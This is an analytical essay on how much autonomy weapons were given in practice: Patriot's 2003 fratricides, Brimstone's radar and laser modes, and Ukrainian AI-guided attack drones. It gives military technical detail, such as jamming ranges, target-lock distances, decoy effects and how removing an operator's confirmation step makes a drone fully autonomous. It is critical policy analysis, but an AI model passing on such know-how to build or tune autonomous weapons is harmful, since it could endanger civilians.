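The first row resembles the heavy attack for which the Army wanted automatic mode, and the last roughly matches the ratio of sorties to missiles in 2003. The software and its error rate are the same in every row. An engineer who tested the computer under the first row's conditions could correctly report that a crew should believe the symbol, but a crew in Iraq that believed it would usually be wrong.

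The real figures were better than in the example. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, or 0.005%. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks, so the software and the crews must have caught almost all of the errors. Yet two of Patriot's eleven launches against supposed missiles hit friendly aircraft. In a sky with 1,000 friendly aircraft for every real target, a system would need an error rate of one in 100,000 to have only one false target for every hundred real ones.

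Confirmation from a second battery helps only if its errors are independent of the first's. If each battery misclassified 0.1% of friendly tracks as missiles, for unrelated reasons, both would make the same mistake on one friendly track in a million. But the batteries near Karbala used the same type of radar and software, and interference between their radars may have created the false track. Their agreement was therefore much weaker evidence than it seemed to the crews.

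Errors also cluster. An average error rate of 0.1% might mean that the computer is nearly always right about aircraft in level flight with a working transponder but often wrong about a descending jet whose transponder has failed. A test that uses only aircraft with working transponders would miss this.

### The missile threat and the shared blame

Patriot's defenders can point out that Iraq was firing real missiles and that Patriot stopped them. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and the missiles caused no damage or deaths among coalition forces. This record is firmer than the one from 1991 because enough other sensors had observed the eight. Riggs reports that one early interception protected a camp with 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters. Crews also expected chemical warheads. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed;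 PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Iraq launched another six missiles, which Patriot left alone because their predicted impact areas did not need defending.

Much of the blame also belongs to factors other than automatic fire. The Tornado had a faulty transponder, its route home took no account of where the Patriot batteries were, and the battery lacked its communications equipment, all of which the British board listed as contributory factors. A working transponder would have prevented the shootdown, as would several other changes.

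Some of this defence is convincing. Switching Patriot off, as some critics wanted after the Tornado's loss, could have exposed thousands of troops to the next missile. But commanders could have tightened the criteria for self-defence against anti-radiation missiles, which was a separate permission, without weakening the defence against ballistic missiles. Aircraft launch most anti-radiation missiles, and Iraq flew no aircraft during the war, though on the third day nobody could be sure it wouldn't.

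The IFF and communications failures are also an argument against Patriot's envelope, which was acceptable only if transponders worked and batteries could talk to their headquarters. Nobody appears to have required either before a battery could fire, even though the IFF had failed repeatedly in exercises. The battery that shot down the Tornado went into action without its link to headquarters but kept its authority to fire.

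### What changed afterwards

The Air Force controlled Patriot units in the field, and after White's death it barred them from firing without specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, since ballistic missiles often leave no time to ask for approval. Iraq happened to fire no more of them.

The restriction outlasted the war, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar limits were still in place. In an undated article by U.S. Air Forces Central, a lieutenant in a Patriot battalion describes waiting for the air control squadron to tell the crews what to engage, and when and where. This is a rare case in which officials narrowed an envelope after an accident and kept it narrow for well over a decade. A commander facing a large missile attack could easily reverse the change, though, because it only affects who holds authority.

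Changes inside the Army were more limited. It increased oversight of engagement decisions, added incidents like those of 2003 to its training, and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. According to Hawley, it did not lengthen training much, and it still moved operators on before they became expert. In operational tests of later software, crews continued to make similar mistakes, particularly when events did not follow the script.

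Little public information exists about which mode Patriot crews have used in the wars of the 2020s, but the same type of misidentification has happened with a different system. On 22 December 2024, during a Houthi attack on an American carrier group, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18, whose two crew members ejected safely. The ship had identified the jet, which was set up as a refuelling aircraft, as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Houthis had fired several missiles and drones at the group that night.

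## Weapons whose envelopes were narrowed

The limits on Patriot after 2003 were a response to deaths, whereas Britain's Brimstone missile was restricted before it was first used in combat. The Royal Air Force (RAF) fielded Brimstone in 2005 to find and destroy tanks by itself, but its crews did not use it that way in combat until 2011.

### How Brimstone finds a tank

Brimstone is a 50-kilogram missile that fast jets fire at vehicles on the ground. During the Cold War the RAF expected to face far more Warsaw Pact tanks than it could stop. According to the British website Think Defence, RAF analysts concluded that a war would end before the service could train new aircrew or receive new aircraft, so each crew had to come back and fly again. The RAF therefore wanted a missile that a crew could launch from a distance before turning away. The government dropped the project in 1990, revived it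 after the 1991 Gulf War and chose Brimstone in 1996, mainly because it gave crews the best chance of survival.

Before launch, the crew enter the target's position and the distances at which the missile should start searching, stop searching, and destroy itself if it has found nothing. The missile flies to the area on autopilot and scans the ground with a short-wavelength radar detailed enough to tell a tank from a truck. Its computer compares each object with a stored library and ignores whatever does not match. If the crew fire several missiles at a column, each takes a different vehicle. They can also give each missile in a salvo of up to twelve its own area to search.

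The US definitions would class Brimstone, like some other missiles, as semi-autonomous if the crew had already found the target vehicles and as autonomous if it had not.

Squadron Leader Mulholland (2006), in *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon*, reports that 21 of the 22 missiles in the RAF's evaluation trials hit. Think Defence quotes an account of trials in California in October 2005 in which 30 of 31 hit, against tanks, self-propelled guns and armoured personnel carriers. These excellent rates measure how often the missile hits a military vehicle on a test range, not how often it would attack a civilian one.

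The RAF already planned to add targets. Mulholland's slides list future software for boats, air defences, "urban environments" and man-made structures. According to the slides, sea trials had confirmed that the missile could track small boats. He also described Brimstone as immediately available for operations.

### The laser-guided version for Iraq and Afghanistan

Britain was then fighting wars with few tanks and many civilians. Defense Media Network's *Dual Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat* explains that a school bus full of children and a pickup truck full of insurgents look much the same to the missile's radar. The rules of engagement required a person to watch each attack until impact, which a crew could not do if the missile chose its target after they had turned away.

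The Ministry of Defence started an urgent purchase in 2007 to add a laser seeker to existing missiles. Someone in an aircraft or on the ground points a laser at the target, and the converted missile follows the reflection. FlightGlobal reported that the head of the RAF, Air Chief Marshal Sir Glenn Torpy, confirmed the funding in June 2008 and said the change would "provide more capability against the targets we're up against at the moment". The converted missile flew its first operational sortie over Iraq that December. Rules of engagement made the purchase necessary, but the published accounts don't name anyone responsible for those rules.

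Developing the original missile cost £370 million, and the laser version added about £10 million, according to a minister's answer to Parliament. Each conversion cost £35,000 to £45,000. The manufacturer had offered a laser-guided Brimstone in 2000, but the ministry did not take it up until crews in two wars needed it.

The conversion returned the choice of target to a person and also widened the range of targets. An airman on the first sortie said his aircraft could now engage people, buildings and fast-moving vehicles. The Phalanx's Block 1B upgrade had made the same two changes.

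In a doctrine note on unmanned aircraft, the UK Ministry of Defence (2011) explained why the same forces accepted automatic fire elsewhere in Afghanistan. It accepted the argument from reaction time for C-RAM guns, and judged that the damage they prevent justifies the collateral damage they might cause. For attacks on the ground, it thought some autonomy was probably achievable already where targets were distinct and had little else around them, and named Brimstone as a source of relevant data. It expected this to be of little help in cluttered towns and coastal waters. The ministry warned that in a counter-insurgency "the insurgent gains every time a mistake is made".

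The ministry never removed Brimstone's radar-only mode. Crews could select radar, laser or both from the cockpit, so only the rules limited the missile's autonomy.

### The salvo at Sebha, 2011

During NATO's campaign in Libya in 2011, the laser-guided version became the RAF's preferred weapon in towns. In July, one missile destroyed a tank sheltering in an alley without damaging the buildings around it. Crews hardly used the radar version until mid-September, when "commanders approved a tank park near Sabha for attack", according to the aviation publication AIN (2011).

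Two Tornados attacked the site, near the desert town of Sebha (also spelled Sabha), on 15 September. They fired 22 Brimstone missiles, including twelve in one salvo from a single aircraft. The British government said in *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya* that they attacked because NATO had located a large concentration of armoured vehicles and Colonel Gaddafi's troops were reportedly shelling civilians in the area. Radar guidance let each missile in a salvo attack a different vehicle at the same time. Until then, crews had fired Brimstones one at a time, guiding them by laser.

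The evidence that the Sebha attack worked is weaker than the missile's reputation suggests. Observers saw seven or eight vehicles on fire, about one for every three missiles. The government thought the missiles had probably destroyed or badly damaged others, and cited the precision of the warhead. Defense Media Network reports a 98% success rate for more than 120 Brimstones in Libya, but most of those were laser-guided shots, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the radar mode works. The RAF had tested salvoes in 2005, but the largest in Think Defence's account of the California trials was six missiles, half the size of the salvo at Sebha.

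Still, commanders had approved one site for one attack after surveillance found military vehicles there, so this was not autonomy creep. The RAF's stock of laser-guided missiles had fallen to single figures at one point in the campaign, which might have made the older missiles more attractive, but the government did not give this as a reason.

### Syria and Ukraine

After the attack at Sebha, Britain used Brimstone more restrictively in its next air campaign. From 2014, RAF crews fought Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, and fired 230 Brimstones in just under two years. According to Unmanned Systems Technology, their rules required them to identify the target by eye and lock the missile on to it before launch. This ruled out the radar search, and crews used the laser from the choice of target to impact.

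Ukraine's need in 2022 was much closer to the one the RAF had bought Brimstone to meet. Russian armour was advancing, and Kyiv urgently asked London for help. Ukraine had no aircraft that could carry the missile, so Ministry of Defence engineers spent a weekend improvising a launcher from a truck, an office laptop and a generator from a DIY shop, according to the Independent, as cited in Ukrinform's *Britain develops ground-based platforms to launch Brimstone missiles specially for Ukraine* (2023). Reports of its use began in May 2022.

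The first missiles were probably the original radar-only type. Justin Bronk, an air power specialist, says in RUSI's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots* that they find and destroy vehicles in an area their operators assign, and he calls Brimstone the closest thing to a fully autonomous weapon the war had yet seen. He adds that the missiles communicate to avoid hitting the same target. It is doubtful that the early type did this, because Mulholland's slides describe missiles that divide up the targets by release order and preset search areas, and list a data link as a future improvement.

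The British government decided to supply the missiles, and Ukrainian forces decided where to use them. The manufacturer had fired Brimstones from the ground in trials as early as 1999, so ground launch was not new. Telling enemy tanks from friendly ones was harder, since both armies use the T-72 and its radar signature does not show which side a tank belongs to. Crews have to rely on the search area and on a setting that stops the missile from looking for targets until it has passed over friendly troops. There is no public record of trials for these conditions before the first use.

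Later that year, Britain began to deliver Brimstone 2, which also has a laser seeker. The missile can select a target from a pre-programmed list or follow a laser, according to Forces News' *Brimstone 2*. Business Insider explains that Ukrainian troops would want the laser because much of the fighting was in towns and villages, and a person could steer the missile to the right vehicle. So in Ukraine too, a person could again guide the missile in the places where a radar search was most likely to go wrong.

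### The anti-ship Tomahawk

The US Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile is best known for attacking targets on land, but in the 1980s the Navy also had a version for sinking ships beyond the horizon. Sailors fired it in the general direction of an enemy ship. According to the reference page *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, the missile began a winding search near the ship's expected position, trying to detect the ship's radar and using its own radar until it could lock on to a target.

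It was hard to know what the missile would find. It flew at about 500 knots, so it took half an hour to reach a target 250 nautical miles away. In that time a ship making 30 knots could move 15 nautical miles in any direction, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 700 square nautical miles. At twice the range the circle is four times as large. A merchant ship might well be inside it. The crew's report of the target's position would also have been some minutes old at launch.

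The U.S. Naval Institute attributes the weapon's short life to this problem, since the fleet could not then identify and target ships several hundred miles away. The Navy withdrew the anti-ship version in 1994 and converted the missiles for attacks on land, according to Seaforces Online's *RGM-109 Tomahawk UGM TLAM*. The Navy gave up little by doing so, because the Soviet Union, whose fleet had been the obvious target, had broken up three years earlier.

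Nothing in these accounts suggests that the Navy objected to a missile that searched for targets by itself, and it returned to the idea as sensors improved. Defense Industry Daily's *Tomahawk’s Chops* describes later work by Raytheon and the Navy on a sensor that would let the missile home in on the radar signals of ships and air defences, as a step towards finding moving targets on its own.

### The SGR-A1 on the Korean border

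The SGR-A1 is a sentry gun that the South Korean company Samsung Techwin built for the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas. Its cameras detect people, and according to Human Rights Watch (2012) it can fire if a person gives the command. According to SecurityInformed, the company has reported deploying its sentry robots along the zone.

Sources disagree about whether the gun can also fire without a command. Lawfare collects evidence that the gun can. The head of the Samsung team said in 2007 that "the ultimate decision about shooting should be made by a human, not the robot". Lawfare takes this to imply that the robot can decide, but an engineer could say the same of a gun with no such function. Better evidence comes from a report by California Polytechnic State University for the US Office of Naval Research, which describes an autonomous function. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and several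 news organisations also say the gun has one. Samsung Techwin has denied it.

The many reports do not settle whether the guns could fire automatically, because some may repeat others and none is an official specification or describes an automatic shot. The safest conclusion is that guns of this family reached the border and that a person had to authorise fire. If an automatic option existed, the users kept the envelope narrower than the machine allowed.

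They had little reason to widen the envelope. Someone walking at 5 km/h takes 12 minutes to cover a kilometre, and a fixed gun is easy to connect to a control room, so requiring an operator's consent has almost no drawback. A mistake could be grave, because the person in the sights might be a defector or a surrendering soldier. Human Rights Watch published a photograph of the gun in a test with a man playing a surrendering enemy.

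### What kept the limits narrow

Brimstone is the best case for telling the reasons apart, because much the same missile was used in different wars. The entries for need and doubt in this table are judgements based on the accounts above.

| Use | Doubt about what was in the area | Need for the missile to search by itself | Laser available | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq and Afghanistan, from 2008 | High | Low | Yes | Laser |
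| Sebha, September 2011 | Low | Moderate, many vehicles at once | Yes, but few missiles at one stage | Radar |
| Iraq and Syria, from 2014 | High | Low | Yes | Laser |
| Ukraine, spring 2022 | Varied | High | Probably not | Radar |

The RAF used the radar mode at Sebha, in Libya, even though it had laser-guided missiles that made it easy to keep a person involved. The political risk was also high, because NATO was in Libya under a UN mandate and a salvo that killed civilians would have been a disaster for it. Sebha was different because surveillance had shown commanders a large group of military vehicles in a place where they thought the missiles were unlikely to find anything else. In Ukraine there was more doubt about what the missiles might find, but the need for them was greater, and the first ones gave crews no laser to fall back on.

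The restriction on Brimstone therefore applied only while the reasons for it did. It held while crews were fighting insurgents among civilians, was lifted for the one attack where the doubt had gone, and applied again over Syria when the doubt returned. This is arguably how limits on a weapon should work. But a commander under pressure can misjudge how much doubt remains, and nothing in the missile would prevent the attack.

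The Navy's limit on the anti-ship Tomahawk was harder to reverse than the RAF's limit on Brimstone. The RAF could restore Brimstone's radar search by approving a target, but the Navy had converted its missiles, so restoring their search for ships took new sensors and a development programme. This gave officials time and several occasions to object.

The *2023 BRIMSTONE datasheet* from MBDA, the missile's manufacturer, still lists "fire-and-forget simultaneous target engagement" beside the two laser modes, and states that the missile meets the requirements of Protector, the RAF's new armed drone. In October 2026 the Ministry of Defence told Parliament that Brimstone 3 had operational clearances on Protector. The published summary of that answer does not specify which of the three modes the clearances cover.

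## Ukrainian drones that steer themselves when the radio link fails

Brimstone's crews in Afghanistan kept control of each missile by having someone hold a laser on the target until impact. The pilot of a small attack drone in Ukraine relies on a radio link, which Russian jammers can cut. Ukrainian manufacturers therefore added terminal guidance, which steers the drone over the last stretch after the pilot has chosen the target. Most of these drones are semi-autonomous under the US definitions because a person selects the target. Even so, their engagement envelope has widened a good deal in about two years, as the software has been adapted to more kinds of target and drone.

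### How jamming defeats a piloted drone

The most common attack drone of the war is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap aircraft, usually with four propellers, that carries a camera and an explosive charge. The pilot watches the camera's picture over a radio link and steers by hand until the drone hits something.

A jammer drowns out the link with radio noise. Russia does this in two ways, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. Large transmitters disrupt links over wide areas, while portable ones protect a valuable vehicle or position out to about 200 to 300 metres. The study is based on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials.

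A portable jammer cuts a drone's radio link in the last seconds before impact. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes nine seconds to cross a 250-metre jamming zone and reach its target. During that time the operator can't see the drone's video or steer it, so even a small error in its course goes uncorrected, and a truck can escape by turning. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends, and Ukrainian jammers interfere with Ukrainian drones.

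Axe (2026) reports in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian drone team in the winter of 2024–25, came away "a bit disillusioned", partly because of jamming.

Jamming is only one reason FPV missions fail. Frontline operators told CSIS that these missions usually succeed 10 to 15% of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots reach only 30 to 50%. The signal can lag by two or three seconds, and in that time a truck moving at 60 km/h covers 33 to 50 metres. Fatigue and bad weather add to the pilot's errors. A computer on the drone avoids the lag and doesn't get tired, so armies would have wanted terminal guidance even without jamming.

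### The target lock

The pilot still flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the screen, marks it and switches on the guidance. In a system that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrated to CSIS, a red square then encloses the target. One algorithm follows the target through the video while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps correcting the outline of the target as it moves. If the target drifts to the left of the picture, the drone turns left.

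All of this happens on board, so the attack can continue after the link fails. If the link survives, the pilot can still make small corrections, for example towards a tank's thinner armour. The lock has to happen before the drone comes within range of the jammer. Software that takes over 500 metres from the target can get the drone through a 300-metre jamming zone, but a pilot who has to wait until 200 metres may lose the link before locking on.

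NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes one of the company's tests, in a field outside Kyiv. The target was a dilapidated car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. The pilot selected the car, a red flash confirmed the lock, and he let go of the control stick. The drone, which carried no explosive, then flew itself to it.

*Ukranian Drones*, a magazine report reposted online, describes a crew that switched its Bumblebee drone to computer control and lost the signal during the dive. The drone still hit the wall of a building that piloted drones had missed. The crew could not tell whether they had harmed any Russian soldiers, but expected those inside to move.

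### Hit rates and who supplied them

The best-known performance figures come from a CSIS study, whose interviewees estimated success rates of around 10 to 20% for ordinary drones and 70 to 80% for drones with autonomous navigation. People from several military organisations and companies agreed on these estimates, but they build, buy or use the drones, and the study does not break the figures down by target, weather or strength of jamming.

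CSIS summarizes the gain as three- to fourfold, the cautious end of its own ranges, because a rise from 10% to 80% would be eightfold. It also writes that one or two guided drones can often do the work of eight or nine. This is much the same claim, since a 12% hit rate means about eight launches per hit and a 75% rate means between one and two.

In November 2025, RBC-Ukraine cited a Le Monde report on a small trial of The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module in which all of the first ten launches hit. A drone with an 80% hit rate would hit ten out of ten about one time in nine, so the trial is consistent with the estimates above and gives little reason to raise them.

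The Fourth Law put the cost of a module at $50 to $100. At that price, the army would be right to buy modules even if the makers have greatly exaggerated the disputed hit rates. Suppose a drone costs $500 and hits 15% of the time, so that each hit costs about $3,300. A $100 module that raised the hit rate to 75% would cut this to $800, but it would pay for itself at any hit rate above 18%.

The number of guided drones is harder to establish. According to CSIS, Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, about half a percent of that year's nearly two million. In TechUkraine's *Ukraine’s NORDA Dynamics Lands $1M to Scale War-Tested AI Drone Technology* (2025), the chief executive of NORDA Dynamics, another Ukrainian maker, claimed "tens of thousands of combat applications" for its modules. Two months later, *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov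 and Hunder, 2025) reported dozens of such systems, some in thousands of drones.

These large numbers are probably a small share of Ukraine's FPV drones. The Australian Army Research Centre puts Ukrainian production in 2025 at 4.5 million FPV drones a year, so even 90,000 guided ones would have been 2%. The share has probably risen since. In September 2025 the manufacturer Vyriy began to fit the TFL-1 as standard on one of the most widely used drones at the front, according to Litnarovych's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones*.

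The Hornet is a fixed-wing drone with a range of well over 100 km, made by Perennial Autonomy, a company backed by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Okunev (2026) spent several days with a Hornet crew for *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front*. The deputy commander for drones in the crew's unit said the unit now made as many successful strikes in a day as it used to make in a week. President Zelensky said that Ukrainian strikes beyond 20 km had quadrupled between February and April 2026, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026).

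Both figures count successful strikes but not launches, so they don't show the hit rate. A unit that launches seven times as many drones will get about seven times as many hits even if guidance doesn't improve. The Hornet is plentiful and cheap. Julian Röpke, an analyst at the German newspaper Bild, estimates that it costs under €5,000. The deputy commander credited the drone along with better tactics, experienced crews and closer work with intelligence units.

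### How far out the software takes over

The distance at which the software can lock on to a target has grown, though less steadily than the best figures suggest. The last column of the table gives the flying time from lock to impact for a drone flying at 100 km/h towards a stationary target.

| Reported | System and distance | Who supplied the figure | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Earlier systems, 300 m | Interviewees of CSIS | 11 seconds |
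| March 2025 | Average in combat, 1 km | Interviewees of CSIS | 36 seconds |
| March 2025 | Best conditions, 2 km | Interviewees of CSIS | 72 seconds |
| November 2025 | TFL-1, 400–500 m | Le Monde, cited by RBC-Ukraine | 14 to 18 seconds |
| November 2025 | Unnamed system, 2–3 km | A pilot quoted by Pavlov and Hunder | 72 to 108 seconds |
| May 2026 | Hornet, 300–500 m | Russian studies of wreckage | 11 to 18 seconds |
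| October 2026 | The Fourth Law's drone, 500 m | NPR | 18 seconds |

*American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026), the source of the Hornet figures, uses Russian analyses and open sources to avoid revealing anything new to the Russian army. Even in the newest reports, two of the best-known systems take over steering at 500 metres or less. That distance is enough to beat a portable jammer, and a crew that waits to hand over control gets a better look at the target.

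The 2–3 km figure involves more than tracking. The pilot, who uses the call sign Mex, explained that the system has a memory of motorcycles, cars and so on. If he places the mark while the drone is still two or three kilometres from a car, the mark adjusts itself to the car, which is probably the target he intended, whereas a simple tracker would follow whatever was under the mark.

This kind of recognition also lets a drone find a target again after losing sight of it. A tracker that only follows a patch of pixels may lose a truck when it passes behind trees or smoke, but software that can recognize trucks can search for it on the other side. The German company Helsing advertises this ability for its HX-2 drone. If two similar trucks were driving together, the software might well follow the wrong one after the smoke. It would in effect have selected a target that the pilot had not, and with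 the link down nobody would know.

### Software that proposes targets

Software that can recognise a truck can also point it out to the operator. The Ukrainian company ZIR sells a module that detects and locks on to targets by itself from 1 km away, according to CSIS. The Hornet's software labels what it detects on the operator's screen, and the operator decides what to attack. Okunev describes the operator giving a "confirm" command and placing a cursor over the vehicle.

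A person still makes the choice, but from options the software has already selected. The Patriot crew that spared the second F/A-18 in 2003 had time, data and a habit of doubting the computer. A Hornet operator with a clear picture of a lone truck on a military supply road may have all three. An operator is less certain to have them after many hours of near-continuous launches, which the Hornet crew described to Okunev with some pride.

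Accounts differ somewhat on how independently the Hornet operates. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a drone regiment analyst and former operator, insists in the Ukrainian news report *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (24 Канал, 2026) that the operator makes the final choice of target. Journalists cited by Modern Ghana concluded that the software's exact role in the decision to strike was very hard to establish. Perennial Autonomy declined to discuss the piloting system with them.

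Shumlianskyi adds that in some cases a Hornet changed its target and attacked infantry. This is poor evidence that the software changed targets on its own, because an operator with a working link could have ordered the change and the report seems to come from the Russian side. But wreckage cannot show whether the software or an operator made the change, and the maker has not answered the question.

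According to Small Wars Journal (2026), by August 2026 drones in Ukraine fairly commonly operated without a constant live link, and the new development was a reported test in which drones chose their own targets.

### Moving targets, night and more types of drone

Manufacturers claimed early on that their drones could hit moving targets. In March 2025 one told CSIS that its system could engage vehicles at up to 64 km/h, and manufacturers credited another, the VGI-9, with up to 80 km/h. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, which looks ahead to 2027 and so probably dates from mid-2025, includes a warning that the drones "can’t hit moving trucks yet". Both accounts may be accurate if one or two systems could hit moving vehicles in good conditions and most could not.

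Later evidence comes from users as well as makers. A soldier in the TFL-1 trial said the module could track a moving target from 400 metres, and Hornet crews say the lock holds even when a driver speeds up or swerves. Both are harder tests than tracking an employee's car on a dirt road outside Kyiv.

Darkness has limited the software because most of these systems rely on a camera. CSIS lists night, fog, rain and snow among the conditions that weaken target recognition. The Fourth Law now offers day and night versions of its drone, according to Defence Connect's *The Fourth Law announces successful results*. Russian observers have reported Hornet attacks at dusk and, from early spring 2026, experiments with a thermal camera. A thermal image shows heat instead of colour, so a recognition model that works by day may need new training data and new tests before anyone relies on it at night.

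According to Axe, short-range FPV drones began receiving guidance on a large scale in 2025, followed in 2026 by fixed-wing drones that attack supply routes. This extended guided attacks from the trenches to roads far behind them. TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* describes strikes on trucks, fuel tankers, railway cars and vessels up to 150 miles from the front. Civilians living under occupation use the same roads as the Russian lorries.

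The modules spread easily because makers design them to fit many drones. *Ukraine's Pursuit of Drone Autonomy*, published by Ukraine's Arms Monitor, reports that Ukrainian forces used 400 types of drone in a single month, and NORDA says that its module is compatible with most platforms. Integration can still be slow, and ZIR's kit took several weeks to a month to fit to a new type of drone. A module that has hit tanks from one kind of drone is still unproven on another that flies faster, turns more slowly or carries its camera at a different angle.

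In April 2026, another drone with the TFL-1 received the official code that permits large-scale procurement (Smith, 2026, *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone*).

### No way to call off the attack

Ukrainian policy is that a person decides on each strike, and operators can override the software while the radio link works. The software matters most once the link fails, and nobody can then stop the attack if the driver of the targeted vehicle turns out to be a civilian or soldiers climb out with their hands up.

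Armies have long accepted weapons that they cannot recall, such as artillery shells, which may take a minute to land. But a shell falls on a place that the crew chose, whereas a guided drone follows an object wherever it goes. In the 72 seconds that a drone needs to fly 2 km, a truck at 60 km/h covers 1.2 km. If the truck starts 2 km away and drives directly away from the drone, the chase lasts three minutes and ends 3 km down the road from where the truck started. The crew may have checked that there were no houses near the truck at the moment of lock, but the truck may be in a village by the time the drone reaches it.

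Locks at 500 metres or less mostly avoid this, because the surroundings rarely change much in 18 seconds. A longer lock distance also means the weapon operates alone for longer, although a buyer comparing two modules would probably notice only the better range.

### Decoys, paint and similar objects

Both armies put out inflatable tanks and dummy guns. If a drone has only terminal guidance, a decoy has to fool only the pilot, because the software will steer into an inflatable tank as accurately as into a real one. If the software also proposes targets, it may label the decoy a tank on the pilot's screen, and the label may then mislead the pilot.

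CSIS suggests that software trained on combat footage may notice signs of a decoy that a person would miss, yet it also lists decoys among the most pressing problems for target recognition. Both claims can be true if the advantage keeps shifting between the software and the decoys. Developers have to retrain their models as the enemy's methods change. The Institute for the Study of War similarly says in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that such drones still depend on an operator to identify the target and on people to adapt the model to new environments.

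Russian units have begun painting trucks in black and white zebra stripes, apparently to confuse the Hornet's software. The Omega crew told Okunev that they welcomed this, though they would be unlikely to admit it if the stripes worked. The stripes could plausibly backfire, because civilians don't paint their trucks that way, so a person watching the screen would immediately recognize a striped truck as Russian military.

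Ordinary vehicles are the hardest objects to tell apart. ZIR's software can identify infantry, tanks and artillery, as well as civilian cars and minivans, but its labels give only the type of vehicle, not who is in it. If an army moves supplies in vans, its enemy has a military reason to attack vans, and only context can distinguish a van carrying supplies from one carrying a family.

Guided drones also miss. Shumlianskyi says the Hornet sometimes missed when its software failed to account for small obstacles, and operators told CSIS to expect a hit within a "reasonable" radius rather than on an exact point.

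### Fibre-optic drones and other ways to keep the pilot

Ukrainian forces also counter jamming with fibre-optic drones, which a pilot controls until impact. The drone unwinds a thin cable behind it as it flies, and the cable carries the video and steering commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. The pilot can see the target throughout and turn away at the last second.

Fibre-optic drones have spread quickly and account for 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (Vivdych, 2026). That is a far larger share than any published figure for AI guidance. The drone must carry the whole cable, which reduces its range and payload, and the cable can snag or break. It therefore suits attacks near the front much better than attacks on a truck 100 km away.

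Relay aircraft can carry a radio signal over hills, and a satellite link can reach deep behind the front. The Hornet uses satellite terminals, but according to Zhluktenko the signal may drop out in a steep dive, and the drone then finishes the attack using its target lock.

Jamming therefore makes guidance attractive but not essential, at least at short range. Guidance would have other advantages even if the radio link never failed. Mykyta Rozhkov of the drone maker Frontline Robotics told journalists that autonomy also lets one operator control more drones, which matters to a country with fewer soldiers than its enemy. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous features in half an hour to a day, whereas learning to fly an FPV drone by hand used to take many hours of practice. An army short of people has reason to let drones steer themselves over the last 500 metres, and later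 perhaps over a longer distance, even without jamming.

### The case that a guided drone misses less

Ukrainian defenders of self-guidance argue that a self-steering drone should be compared with one that has lost contact with its pilot, which still carries its explosive and still comes down somewhere. At a 15% success rate, there are between five and six failures for each hit, though some of the failed drones crash harmlessly or never arm. At 75%, there is about one failure for every three hits. Near a town, that difference could spare many people from stray explosives. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who founded The Fourth Law, told NPR that the drones are "just sort of calculators" and that a person decides how to use them. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* presents the question as a balance between survival and ethics for a country under attack.

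The argument about misses is strong, and critics who compare guided drones with an ideal pilot on a perfect link are assuming conditions that are rare at the front. But guidance only helps a drone reach the chosen target, and does not correct a bad choice. Suppose that pilots choose the wrong object one time in twenty. Five out of every 100 hits will then be on the wrong object, with or without guidance. If guidance raises the success rate from 15% to 75%, however, the number of wrong hits per 100 launches rises from about one to about four.

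Whether the improvement makes civilians safer depends on how the army uses it. If the army stops after the same number of hits as before, it causes the same number of wrong hits and far fewer strays. If it keeps launching, as the Hornet units have, both the military gains and the wrong hits grow.

The error rate also depends on how well the pilot could see at the moment of lock. At 3 km, a car looks about as long as a millimetre does at arm's length. Zoom helps, but a pilot who locks on at that distance may be relying on the software even to identify the target as a car, and can't know who is driving it.

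## Ukraine's trials of drones that choose their own targets

Some Ukrainian developers have launched drones that search an area and pick a target without a pilot. This goes further than locking on from 3 km away, where a pilot still chooses the target. Two sets of trials are on record, one near Chasiv Yar in about 2024 and one in Crimea that a former defence minister described in July 2026. The drones in both would fall under the US definition of an autonomous weapon system. Most of what the public knows about the trials comes from two men who promote the technology.

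### From a marked target to a searched area

A drone with terminal guidance has to keep one marked object in view and fly into it. To find its own target, it also needs the coordinates of an area and a way to detect when it has arrived. Its software then checks each camera frame for the kinds of object its developers trained it to recognise, and gives every match a score. When a score passes a threshold, the software itself locks onto the object. If several objects pass, it needs a rule for choosing one, such as taking the nearest.

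Letting a drone choose its own targets can take only a small engineering change. *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, by craigssmith, says that earlier systems could navigate by themselves, keep going under jamming and complete the strike, and needed a person only to choose the target. The Hornet's software proposes targets and waits for the operator to confirm one. In principle, a developer could make such a drone fully autonomous by removing the confirmation step.

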